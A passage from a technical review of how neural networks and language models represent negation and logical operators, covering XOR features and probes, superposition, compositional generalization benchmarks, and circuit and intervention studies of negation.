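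The model might also compute XORs because they are useful. Early layers run before it is determined which combinations later layers will use, so it could be efficient to compute many in advance and leave most of them unused. The commenter who proposed this predicted that XORs would become rarer in models trained to be sparse or compressed into smaller ones. Shah noted that XORs with "not" in particular could be useful for interpreting negated text.

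This purposeful account has a mathematical limit. Another commenter used a theorem by Forster to prove that if n features can occur in every combination, a state needs at least 2^(n/2) numbers to make all their XORs linearly readable, including XORs of three or more features. LLaMA-2-13B's states have 5,120 numbers, so this is possible for at most 24 features (original derivation). The model can so make only a small fraction of all possible XORs readable, though these could include most XORs of two features.

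### A new threat to probes or an old one

Marks worried that these XORs could mislead probes. Suppose an analyst trains a probe for A on data where B is always false. A and "A XOR B" then have the same value in every example, so the probe puts weight on both. When B is true, the XOR has the opposite value to A and pulls the probe towards the wrong answer. If the directions for A and "A XOR B" are equally long, the probe then does no better than chance, by the sign-flip calculation from the transfer tests.

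He considered this a new kind of problem. Analysts already knew to look for features that correlate with the label, but here B never varies in the training data, so it seems irrelevant. Shah replied that the problem was an ordinary spurious correlation, between A and "A XOR B", and that researchers already knew that a feature held constant in training could cause failures later.

Marks agreed that the problem could be described this way, but argued that it would be much harder to fix. An analyst can balance a dataset for a few suspicious features, but 100 features have 4,950 pairwise XORs to balance. Shah seems right about the mechanism. Marks is also right about the difficulty of fixing it, unless the XORs are too weak to matter.

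Shah thought they usually would be. His argument depends on *salience*, meaning how much the states vary along a feature's direction. If A's direction is twice as long as the XOR's, the probe's margin when B is true is still (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 60% of its original size, and its accuracy may not fall at all. Shah expected such a difference because accidental XORs should have low salience and because training should devote more of the network's resources to features that are useful more often.

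Marks's data partly support this. He ranked directions by how much the model's internal states varied along them across his dataset. "Not" appeared along the first direction and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth on. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked well on Bob's. However, probes trained on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones, as other studies have found.

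Salience therefore can't protect every probe, since in early layers the truth of the statement without "not" can be more salient than the truth of the whole statement. Marks raised the related objection that some XORs are themselves useful and strongly represented, so they can't all be accidental. Shah agreed, and expected that the strong XORs are represented because they are useful and that the weak ones are accidental.

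### Later work on computation in superposition

Research on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its states have dimensions, has since clarified how combinations can arise by accident. In their survey of this work, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a successful probe for "and" may detect a function already available in random activations.

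Their warning is based on a proof by Hänni and colleagues about a single ReLU layer with random weights, whose input features are either on or off. If few features are on at once and the layer is wide enough, a linear reading can recover the conjunction of every pair of features with small error. To read one pair, they add the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtract the others. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of neurons, so halving it takes about four times as many. XOR equals a + b − 2ab, where ab is the conjunction, so it can be read linearly too. They suggest that this could explain Marks's results. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) similarly takes the proof as a sign that such constructions may occur naturally.

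The proof and the tests on random networks make different assumptions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the commenter's test, every feature was always 1 or −1, so none was ever off, and each pair was subject to interference from all the others. Copying the features many times reduced the number of distinct features relative to the network's width. In the shuffled LLaMA, only faint traces of "Alice" and "not" may have reached the final full stop (original suggestion). The proof shows that training is not always necessary for combinations to be readable, but Marks's test suggests that it was necessary in his case.

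Training can produce the same kind of by-product. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to output the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. In the trained network, every neuron contributed to every output. Although the network was trained only on AND, a different linear reading of the same neurons gives XOR or any other truth table. Freezing the first layer at random values gave a similar pattern of readings, with somewhat larger error.

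Newgas also suggests why probes for simple features generalize even though XORs can be read out too. In this network, the weights for reading an XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for reading one input (original derivation from the published weights). Common training methods penalize large weights, so they would favour a probe that reads the single input when either would work. This fits Shah's view that derived features are less salient, although Newgas notes that the preference can reverse under one type of penalty.

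When more inputs were on at once, some of the networks stopped computing conjunctions. Their output for a pair was roughly 0.4 times the number of inputs in the pair that were on. A probe with a suitable cutoff could still read "and" from this output, just as in the first table.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network with 50 neurons learned to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs. The result shows how heavily a trained network can share its neurons, although the task involves no logic. According to Shi and colleagues, each input used five to seven neurons. If the network had assigned six to each input at random, about 56% of pairs of inputs would share at least one (original derivation). Inputs that share a neuron can interact there even if the interaction serves no purpose.

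An earlier version of this experiment also shows the risk of inferring computation from a good score. Shi and colleagues explain that the network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but its target also included a linear mixture of the inputs. When researchers removed the mixture, the network lost its advantage over a simple baseline.

### What readability shows about a fitted operator

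The result for a fitted "and" depends on whether the network processed the two statements separately or together. Suppose it processed them separately and an additive map combined the two states. A new linear probe could then read "and" from the output with a high cutoff and "or" with a low one. Fixing the probe in advance would not prevent this, because the map's constant term can shift the scores instead. The same map and probe cannot exceed 75% accuracy on XOR if the four truth-table rows are equally common. A bilinear map can reach 100%, but only because it multiplies the states itself. In both cases, the XOR score reflects the form of the map and not the network (original derivation).

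The result is more informative if both statements were in the same input. A linear probe can't create an interaction, so if it reads XOR well on new examples, the network's own layers must have produced one. This is evidence of nonlinear mixing, but not of a reusable "and" or "or". The analyst can estimate the interaction directly from four matched inputs, as

w = h(1, 1) − h(1, 0) − h(0, 1) + h(0, 0)

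and compare its size, relative to v and u, with the same measurement in a network with random weights. If w also points in a similar direction for many different pairs of statements, that would be some evidence of a general operation. An interaction that varied unpredictably from pair to pair would look more like interference (original proposal).

Even a consistent interaction might have no effect on the model's answers. Hänni and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 in which small changes to an internal state barely affected the output. They regard this as weak evidence that networks correct small errors. Later layers could remove a faint XOR signal in the same way.

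*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that a truth probe reads in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with those the model uses. The researchers split the probe's direction into features, using a tool that describes each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and by estimated influence on the model's behaviour, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed it in 6%, and removing random ones in 1%. The probe therefore read some features that the model used and others that had little effect on its output, and the probe's weights alone did not distinguish between them.

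## Networks trained with some operator combinations held out

Other research examines a network's answers rather than its hidden states. In a test of *systematic generalization*, researchers train a network on data that omit one combination of familiar parts, then test it on that combination. Suppose the training data contain "not (a and b)" and "a or b", but never "not (a or b)". A network that learned a single, general "not" should handle the missing case, but one that learned a separate rule for negating each operator would have no rule for negating "or".

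Every part of a held-out combination has to appear somewhere in training. Otherwise the test would involve an unseen part instead of an unseen combination, as *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) points out for image generators. Researchers therefore need control over the training data, and most of these studies use small networks trained on artificial languages.

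### SCAN and COGS

SCAN, one of the best-known tests, comes from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into action sequences such as JUMP JUMP. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. When Lake and Baroni trained several types of recurrent network on a random 80% of the commands, the best type got 99.8% of the rest right. In another test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all combinations. The best type then got 1.2% of the compound "jump" commands right.

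The hidden states suggest why. In one of these networks, the state for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the state for "look", but the state for "jump" had a similarity of at most 0.15 with the state for any other training command. The network had not represented "jump" as the same kind of thing as "run". A "twice" operator fitted to the other verbs would probably fail on "jump" too, because the state for "jump" is far from the states used to fit the operator (original derivation).

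High scores did not always mean that a network had learned a rule either. For "turn left", which also appeared only by itself in training, the best type of network got 90.3% of the compound commands right, probably because the corresponding action occurs in the outputs for many other commands, such as "walk left". But one network that correctly interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" failed on "jump right and turn left".

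*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes and colleagues, 2019) used a string-editing task in which "repeat swap A B" becomes "B A B A". Different types of network failed on different kinds of held-out data. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) had networks translate English sentences into logical notation. Their accuracy was 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but 16–35% on 21 kinds of new combination. For example, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in training but as subjects in the test.

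Part of this gap comes from the notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the output format that strongly affect scores. A network may therefore interpret a sentence correctly but fail to write the answer in an unfamiliar form.

### Practice and variety in training

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, showed that the right training can produce the missing ability. They trained a standard transformer on a stream of small tasks. In each task, the network received some example instructions with their outputs, then had to interpret new instructions. Word meanings changed between tasks, so the network had to infer them from the examples rather than memorize them. On SCAN, this training reduced the error on compound "jump" commands from 99.27% to 0.22%.

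The method still failed on every SCAN command that required longer outputs than in training, and on every COGS sentence with a new structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when the training tasks include the kind of generalization the test requires. For logic, this suggests that practice in negating new variables might not help a network negate new operators (original derivation).

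More varied training data can help even without such practice. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, returned to the COGS sentences in which phrases like "the cake on the plate" become subjects. They kept these sentences out of the training data but added other kinds of noun phrase. Each row of the table also includes the additions from the rows above it.

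| Training data | Accuracy on the held-out subjects (%) |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase | 1.7 |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2 |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Artificial noun phrases | 92.4 |

The amount of data does not explain the gain, because the first row already includes 60% more sentences of the original kinds. Adding new tenses, which don't add kinds of noun phrase, made little difference. Moisio and colleagues argue that a network needs many different constructions of the same type before it treats them as interchangeable. In versions of SCAN, they found that this variety mattered about equally for new words and new structures.

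### Generating assignments that satisfy a formula

In logic, truth tables determine which answers are correct. Bowman, Manning and Potts (2016) studied whether networks could learn tree-structured composition without a tree-structured architecture, and Lake and Baroni list their work among studies that gave mixed results overall. Evans and colleagues (2018) built the tree structure into PossibleWorldNet, which predicted whether one formula follows from another and generalized to longer formulas and to different numbers of variables. NeuroSAT (2019) represented each formula as a graph and learned to predict, with 85% accuracy, whether any assignment of truth values could make it true. For most formulas that could be true, its developers could also extract a suitable assignment from its hidden activations, although they had not trained it to produce one.

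In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) tested whether networks can negate an operator that they never negated in training. Success on longer formulas does not demonstrate this ability. Their networks received a formula and had to produce an assignment of truth values that makes it true. For "(not a) and (b or c)", one correct answer is a = 0, b = 1, where 1 means true. The answer can omit c because the formula is then true whatever value c has. The formulas used up to five variables and the operators "not", "and", "or", XOR and "if and only if" (IFF), which is true when both sides have the same truth value.

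This task avoids an objection that Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) raise in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* They argue that the input in SCAN and COGS already specifies the steps, so the network only has to interpret them. In their task, a network has to find moves that turn one board of digits into another. The largest of seven small transformers solved 79.6% of ordinary test problems, but only 55.3% of problems designed so that moves interact in less obvious ways. Like the target board in that task, a logical formula states a goal without specifying how to reach it (original observation).

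Langedijk and colleagues trained four networks on 800,000 formulas. All four used the same kind of transformer to write the answer but differed in the encoder that processed the formula. The researchers accepted any correct assignment, even if it differed from the one in the data.

| Encoder | Ordinary test (%) | Longer formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.1 | 66.2 |
| Transformer given each symbol's position in the formula's tree | 91.0 | 77.4 |
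| Graph network, which links each operator to its operands | 87.0 | 72.3 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent type | 89.7 | 74.7 |

In the original dataset, the right operand of a formula was usually longer than the left. A plain transformer trained on these formulas scored 94.5% on new ones of the same shape but only 56.6% on their mirror images, although all the two-input operators are commutative. Testing only on formulas of the same shape would have missed this failure. Langedijk and colleagues fixed the dataset by swapping operands at random.

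### Seven missing patterns

Langedijk and colleagues then created seven alternative training sets, each missing one pattern. Instead of deleting the examples that contained the pattern, they replaced it where possible with a logically equivalent formula, so the answer in the data remained correct. For instance, they used De Morgan's law to rewrite "not (a or b)" as "(not a) and (not b)".

| Missing pattern | How they removed it | Effect on the plain transformer |
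|---|---|---|
| "not" applied to "and" | Rewrote as (not A) or (not B) | Large drop |
| "not" applied to "or" | Rewrote as (not A) and (not B) | Large drop |
| "not" applied to XOR | Rewrote as A IFF B | Large drop |
| "not" applied to the variable b | Deleted the formulas | Little or none |
| "and" with a negated left operand | Swapped the operands, or rewrote as "not (A or B)" if both were negated | Little or none |
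| "and" applied to an XOR | Deleted the formulas | Little or none |
| IFF applied to a negation | Deleted the formulas | Little or none |

Long random formulas test these patterns poorly because a network can often ignore part of the formula. If the main operator is "or", for example, the network only has to make one side true. So Langedijk and colleagues also built 8,301 shorter formulas from templates. One template uses "or" to join the pattern to a contradiction such as "e and not e", so the network has to make the pattern true. Networks trained on the full data scored at least 97.5% on these formulas, compared with 26% for random guessing.

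The plain transformer could negate a variable it had never seen negated in training, but it could not do the same with an operator. Its accuracy did not fall on formulas without the held-out pattern, so leaving out the pattern had not damaged its general handling of "not" or the other operators. A shortage of data doesn't explain the failures either. The transformer handled all three patterns that were held out by deleting formulas, which removed between 26% and 49% of the training examples. It failed on the three negated operators even though these were held out by rewriting formulas, which kept the training set at full size (original derivation).

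Langedijk and colleagues also tested whether the networks were ignoring the unfamiliar negation, by removing the "not" from each test formula and checking whether the answer changed. The plain transformer ignored the negation most often for all three operators, and the graph network and the LSTM did so least. When the formula is just "not (a or b)", ignoring "not" guarantees a wrong answer, because any assignment that makes "a or b" true makes its negation false. A network that always did this would score below chance, like the inverted truth probes described earlier (original derivation).

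Some other errors looked as if the network had negated only the first operand. For "not (e or c)", the LSTM answered e = 0 and left c open, which would be correct for "(not e) or c". In preliminary experiments, however, Langedijk and colleagues found that ignoring the negation explained the systematic errors better than moving it inside the formula.

### Why negated operators were harder

No encoder made it possible to solve even "not (a or b)" when "not" applied to "or" was missing from training. The other two negated operators gave mixed results:

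| Formula | Complete assignments that make it true | Networks that solved a simple example |
|---|---|---|
| not (a or b) | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| not (a XOR b) | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| not (a and b) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The order matches how easy the answer is to guess, so the successes on simple examples are weak evidence of a general "not" (original derivation). Langedijk and colleagues note that "not (a and b)" is easier to guess, but they attribute the improvements to the other encoders' tree positions, graph connections and recurrence. Both factors may contribute. Ease of guessing cannot explain why one network fails on a formula that another gets right, unless the difference is due to chance, which is hard to rule out because they trained only a few copies of each network.

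The task may also make negated operators difficult (original suggestion). Negating "or" requires making "a or b" false, which a network trained to make formulas true rarely has to do. Even in "(a or b) XOR c", it can make "a or b" true and c false. But many answers involve making b false, so a network can be trained to do this without ever receiving "not b".

A lack of variety is another possible cause. If "not" applied to "or" is missing, only three other operators ("and", XOR and IFF) appear under "not". In the COGS experiments, accuracy stayed low until the training data included several related constructions. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because removing "not b" leaves only four other variables under "not", and the transformer handled that gap. Researchers could test the effect of variety directly by raising the number of other operators under "not" from three to nine,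 since ten of the 16 two-input truth functions depend on both inputs (original proposal).

Langedijk and colleagues conclude that transformers fail to form a unified representation of negation, and doubt that they can learn one from data alone. The evidence supports the first claim for these networks, which had under two million parameters and were trained on only five operators. The second claim is less convincing, because changing the training data removed similar failures on the SCAN and COGS benchmarks. The experiment shows that a network can reach 94% accuracy on ordinary tests without a general "not". It did not test double negation, because "not not" occurs in neither the training data nor the template formulas.

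### Larger networks and broader coverage

Other recent studies had more encouraging results. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained ordinary feedforward networks on tasks that each combined a few modules from a larger set. As they increased the size of the network and the number of combinations in training, performance on unseen combinations became almost perfect. For this to happen, every module had to appear in training, and no group of modules could appear only with one another.

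The number of distinct combinations in training seems to matter more than the amount of data, as *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* reports for image generators. Its models got both properties right for every held-out pair of colour and shape when trained on 75% of the possible pairs. However, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work that coverage of combinations is not always sufficient.

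Total coverage can also be misleading for logic. With five operators and five variables, there are 50 ways to place an operator directly above another symbol, such as "not" above "or". The original logic data contain all of them except "not not", so holding out "not" applied to "or" leaves 48 of the remaining 49 (original derivation). The networks failed despite this 98% coverage. The number of different operators that appear under "not" may be more relevant.

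These experiments are difficult to repeat with large language models because ordinary text combines "not", "and" and "or" in so many ways that researchers rarely know which combinations were absent from a model's training data. Moisio and colleagues describe a study in which pretrained language models handled the difficult COGS subjects easily, but those models had been trained on the same structure elsewhere. Langedijk and colleagues consider it too expensive to train a large reasoning model seven times. They suggest investigating whether small networks can stand in for large ones, which would first require evidence that both solve the task in similar ways.

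Researchers can still test how well a language model combines judgments that it makes correctly on their own. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, did this with multiple-choice options joined by "and", "or" or "neither/nor". "Neither A nor B" means "not (A or B)", the combination that all four small networks failed on. When the language model judged only single answers and a separate program applied the logic, the score on "neither/nor" questions rose from 13.9 to 76.8 out of 100. The language model's errors probably have a different cause from those of the small networks, because "neither/nor" is common in ordinary text.

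Depth, the number of steps a problem requires, is a separate difficulty. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested six large models on artificial logic problems, and all became less accurate as depth increased. But after training on such problems, a model with only 4 billion parameters was still 40% accurate at depth 28, and only one of the six could match that. Training can therefore change these limits considerably, and failures on deep problems do not show that a model lacks a particular combination of operators.

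### Splitting the data for a fitted operator

An analyst who fits a "not" to an existing network faces the same choice of test. A random split puts "not (A or B)" on both sides, with different statements for A and B, so it tests only new examples. Keeping individual statements on one side, as recommended earlier, still lets the map train on every sentence form. To test new operand types and new combinations of operators, the analyst has to hold those out too. One procedure would be as follows (original proposal):

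1. Group the operands by form, such as simple statements, comparisons, conjunctions and disjunctions.
2. Leave out one form at a time, fit the map on the others and test it on the missing form. Use the same number of pairs each time, so that a drop in accuracy cannot come from having less data.
3. For combinations, fit "not" on sentences without "and", and "and" on sentences without "not". Then test the two maps together on "(not A) and B".
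4. Use De Morgan's laws to check the results.

The missing form should still appear inside other operands. Suppose a state contains two numbers, one for truth (1 or −1) and one that is 1 if the statement contains "or" and 0 if it doesn't. A correct "not" reverses the first number and preserves the second. If no fitting statement contains "or", the second number is always 0, and the data don't determine what the map should do with it. Among the equally good matrices, many least-squares programs choose the one with the smallest weights. Fitting the smallest possible change to the identity matrix gives a different result (original derivation):

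```
Smallest weights:   | -1  0 |      Smallest change:   | -1  0 |
                    |  0  0 |                         |  0  1 |
```

Both maps fit the data perfectly, but the first erases the trace of "or" and the second preserves it, so a test on disjunctions would partly measure which default the analyst had chosen. Adding operands such as "A and (B or C)" solves the problem, because they contain "or" without the held-out combination "not (A or B)". The analyst should also follow Redhardt and colleagues' second condition and mix topics and operand forms, so that disjunctions, for example, don't occur only in statements about cities.

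For a fitted operator, "held out" can refer to either the network's training data or the map's fitting data. The meaning of a successful test depends on both (original derivation):

| Combination in the network's training? | Combination in the map's fitting data? | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The map works on new examples of a familiar combination |
| Yes | No | The network represents negation similarly across combinations |
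| No | Yes | The network gives the new combination regular states, though they may lead to wrong answers |
| No | No | The network extends a regular pattern to the new combination |

The last two rows require a network with known training data, like those of Langedijk and colleagues. An analyst could take the plain transformer trained without "not" applied to "or", fit a map for "not" to its states for the other operators, and apply that map to its states for "a or b". If the decoder set both variables to false, the states would support a general negation that the network does not perform by itself (original proposal). The map would have to act on the whole sequence of states, because the decoder reads the states at every position in the formula.

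### When behaviour and structure disagree

Redhardt and colleagues gave some networks an explicit list of the modules in each task. Small networks given this list still failed on new combinations, and it became harder to recover from their deeper layers. Moisio and colleagues cite several studies that also conclude that compositional representations are necessary for compositional behaviour but do not guarantee it.

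Redhardt and colleagues prove that if a network gives correct answers on most combinations, and different combinations require sufficiently different answers, some decoder can recover the parts from its input. The proof doesn't show that the decoder is linear or that the parts are easy to find in the hidden states. But in their experiments, a linear decoder recovered the parts well whenever the network generalized, even if the task description had scrambled them. Across four image generators, how well a linear decoder recovered the parts explained between 49% and 76% of the variation in success between types of scene.

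Detecting the parts of a formula is easier than finding an operator that combines them. If a network ignores an unfamiliar negation, a probe might still detect "not", "or", "a" and "b", because all four symbols are in the input. The probe could therefore be accurate even when the network responds to "not (a or b)" by making "a or b" true. A better test would check whether the decoder gives different answers from the states for "not (a or b)" and "a or b" (original derivation).

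The type of combination also matters. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* finds that broader coverage makes vision models represent concepts as separate components that add together. Addition suits colour and shape, because making an object red need not change its shape. But adding a fixed vector cannot express negation, as shown earlier. A network could therefore use additive structure to generalize perfectly to new pairs of colour and shape, but that structure alone would not give it a negation operator (original derivation).

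## Interventions and circuit studies of negation

An accurate fitted "not", like a successful probe, may describe a regularity that the network never uses. An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the regularity by changing a hidden state while the model runs and observing the effect on its output.

An analyst could run a model on "The door is open", apply the learned negation map N to replace the state h at some layer with N h, and run the remaining layers. If N captures something the model uses, the model should then answer questions as if the door were not open. A failure is harder to interpret than a success because, even if N is correct, later layers can still recover "the door is open" from the unchanged states of other tokens and restore the original answer (original derivation).

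Most interventions on negation have been simpler. In *activation patching*, researchers copy a state, or the output of one component, from one run of the model into another. They may also disable, or *ablate*, a component. Both methods help identify a *circuit*, the set of components that together produce a behaviour.

### Building a representation of "not Y"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou and colleagues worded each of 162 questions in four ways, producing 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each had a matching affirmative prompt with "indeed" in place of "not". For each pair, the researchers chose one word that fits the affirmative prompt ("frog") and one that fits the negated prompt ("dog"). They then checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability as the next word, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

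Six base models with about 7 billion parameters preferred the correct word on 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Yet replacing "indeed" with "not" shifted the model's preference towards the correct word in over 95% of cases. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models do process negation, but something else often overrides the result.

The 95% figure is weak evidence by itself, and the evidence from inside the models is stronger. If "frog" is 50 times as likely as "dog" in the affirmative prompt and 5 times as likely in the negated one, the shift counts as correct even though "frog" is still the more likely word. A "not" that only made the model less certain about everything would also score well (original derivation).

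By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly from the state at the negated phrase. Disabling attention at the last token, a few layers at a time, sharply reduced the model's accuracy when the disabled layers were around layer 14 of 32. Attention in these middle layers therefore appears to carry the effect of negation to the last token, where the model predicts its answer.

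Zhou and colleagues then used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to an intermediate vector. For "not gas", the attention output promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" it promoted "America". Another language model judged whether the words most strongly promoted and suppressed in layers 10 to 18 were related to "not Y" or Y. In over 80% of examples, at least one layer promoted a word related to "not Y", and in over 30%, at least one suppressed a word related to Y. They infer that models mainly construct a representation of "not Y", and suppress Y to a lesser extent.

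The two percentages do not measure the relative strength of these processes. The judge received ten promoted words from each of nine layers, so it had up to 90 chances to find a match, and far more words fit "not gas" than "gas" (original derivation). Counting matches for mismatched phrases would show how many matches occur by chance. The constructed concept is also closer to an antonym than to a logical complement, since "solid" leaves out liquids.

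Zhou and colleagues looked for what overrides negation by restricting the last token's attention to itself and the first token, from a chosen layer to the end of the model. The restriction is mild because those two tokens already received 64–80% of the last token's attention on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, applying it from layer 17 on raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The other five models reached 64–69%. They chose the best layer for each model on the same prompts, so these figures are somewhat optimistic, but a similar improvement in all six models is unlikely to be due to chance.

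They conclude that late attention takes a shortcut, promoting words associated with Y even when the prompt excludes them. Checkpoints from OLMo-2's training support this. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off, which suggests a bias towards the affirmative answer rather than random guessing. But removing the shortcut still leaves about a third of the answers wrong, so it can't be the only problem.

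### Suppressing the original answer

Yoon and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about the negation mechanism. Their benchmark contains 105,048 pairs of original and negated prompts from six existing datasets, with negation expressed as "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When the prompt was negated, the models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases. When they changed it, 87–98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

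Two patterns suggest that the models were not identifying the original answer and then excluding it. They repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, although higher confidence should make the answer easier to exclude. They also tended to give one particular answer especially often to negated questions of a given type, and were especially likely to repeat the original answer when it was that one.

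The researchers traced the mechanism in four models, using only questions on which the model had successfully changed its answer. In Gemma 3-12B, information about "not" passed first to the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", and from there to the last token. The direct route from "not" to the last token had little effect. Three changes followed:

- Some attention heads retrieved less information from the word that determines the answer, such as "Spain".
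- Other heads supported answers of the right type in general, without favouring a particular one.
- Certain neurons promoted particular candidates, which tended to be similar whatever the original answer was.

To check that these components mattered, the researchers reset them to their values from the original question. Resetting five heads moved the model's preference 21.4% of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2.1% for random heads. Resetting 256 neurons moved it 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Doubling the neurons' response to negation made the original answer about 3,900 times less likely on average, but also made the alternative about three times less likely (converted from the published log-probabilities). The neurons therefore mainly suppress the original answer, though their outputs also favour particular alternatives.

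In failed cases, where the model repeated its answer under negation, the same changes occurred but were weaker. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 38% in the original questions to 17% under negation, compared with a fall from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer.

Fine-tuning on alternative answers shows how such a mechanism can be mistaken for general negation. When the original answer was not Gemma's favourite, the model changed it 53% of the time before fine-tuning and 95% after. When the original answer was the favourite, the rate fell from 34% to 19%. The model had apparently learned to rely more heavily on its favourite answers, which a test without the second kind of case would have missed.

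Subtracting the average effect of negation (the constant shift described earlier) comes closest of these interventions to testing a fitted "not". The table shows how often each model gave the original answer to a negated question with and without the subtraction.

| Model | Layer | Without subtraction (%) | With subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6 | 41.8 |
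| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1 | 11.6 |

The choice of layer explains some of the differences. Layer 24 was poorly suited to Llama, where the effect on preferences peaked at layer 13. In a separate experiment on factual questions, subtracting at layer 14 moved Llama's preference 21% of the way back to the original answer, while subtracting at layer 16 moved Qwen's only 5%. The large effect in Gemma therefore doesn't establish that language models in general represent negation as a single direction.

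### Whether the two accounts conflict

The studies used different prompts, and "suppression" means something different in each:

| | Zhou and colleagues' prompts | Yoon and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" | "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
| What the model must avoid | A class named in the prompt | One answer, which the model must recall |
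| Meaning of "suppression" | Lowering words related to the named class | Retrieving less of the original answer |
| Test of success | Which of two words is more likely | A freely generated answer |
| Explanation of failure | Late attention overrides negation | Negation is too weak or favours the original answer |

The two accounts of how negation works are mostly compatible. In both, "not" first affects the words it modifies and reaches the last token in the middle layers, and models promote alternatives as well as suppress something. The balance between the two processes may depend on the prompt. "Not an amphibian" describes a class with familiar members, such as mammals, so the model can build a useful concept from the phrase. There is no such class for "not the capital of Spain", so it may be easier for the model to suppress "Madrid" and fall back on a city it tends to favour (original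 suggestion).

The explanations of failure differ more, but they may describe the same components. If an attention head retrieved "Madrid" too strongly under negation, Zhou and colleagues would call it a shortcut, while Yoon and colleagues would call it insufficient suppression. Applying the late-attention restriction to the second set of questions would help decide between these explanations (original proposal). If the models then gave suitable alternatives, a working negation mechanism must already have been present. If they gave their default answers even when these were wrong, the mechanism itself would be at fault.

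*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) partly supports each side. Rana told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a particular word, such as "Paris", when answering a question. The model broke this rule in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to use the word anyway, and in 44% when it had been very likely to. This matches Yoon and colleagues' finding about confidence. Successes and failures diverged in the last six of 28 layers, which fits Zhou and colleagues' emphasis on late processing. But late attention worked against the forbidden word on average, while the MLPs promoted it, so late attention is not always the source of the problem.

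Rana also shows why a proposed mechanism needs a comparison group. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern alone does not explain the failures.

Evidence from a much smaller model is harder to interpret. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) attributes negation in GPT-2 Small to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. The paper's score measures how much more likely a target word is after an affirmative beginning than after a negated one, and the researchers count a positive score as a failure. But correct negation should produce a positive score when, for example, the target is "Paris" and the beginnings are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not" (original derivation). Disabling the heads raised the score on the researchers' own sentences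 but lowered it slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on an external dataset. Because the effect changed direction and was so small on the external dataset, it is weak evidence of a general negation circuit.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Circuit studies start from a behaviour and look for the components that produce it, whereas *causal abstraction* starts from a proposed algorithm and tests whether the network implements it. The analyst matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, changes both in parallel, and checks whether the algorithm and the network always give the same output.

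Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, applied this idea to negation. They used 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in one word. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the entailment. A short algorithm solves every case:

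1. Determine which of the two words is more specific, and store the result as a variable.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the result.
3. Output whether the first sentence entails the second.

A BERT model trained on ordinary sentence pairs got 94.4% of the affirmative cases right but only 2.2% of the negated ones, so it almost always ignored "not". After further training on some negated pairs, it got 90% right on negated pairs whose swapped words had not appeared in that training. Probes could read the algorithm's variable from nearly all the states tested, with high selectivity, but this did not show that the model used the variable.

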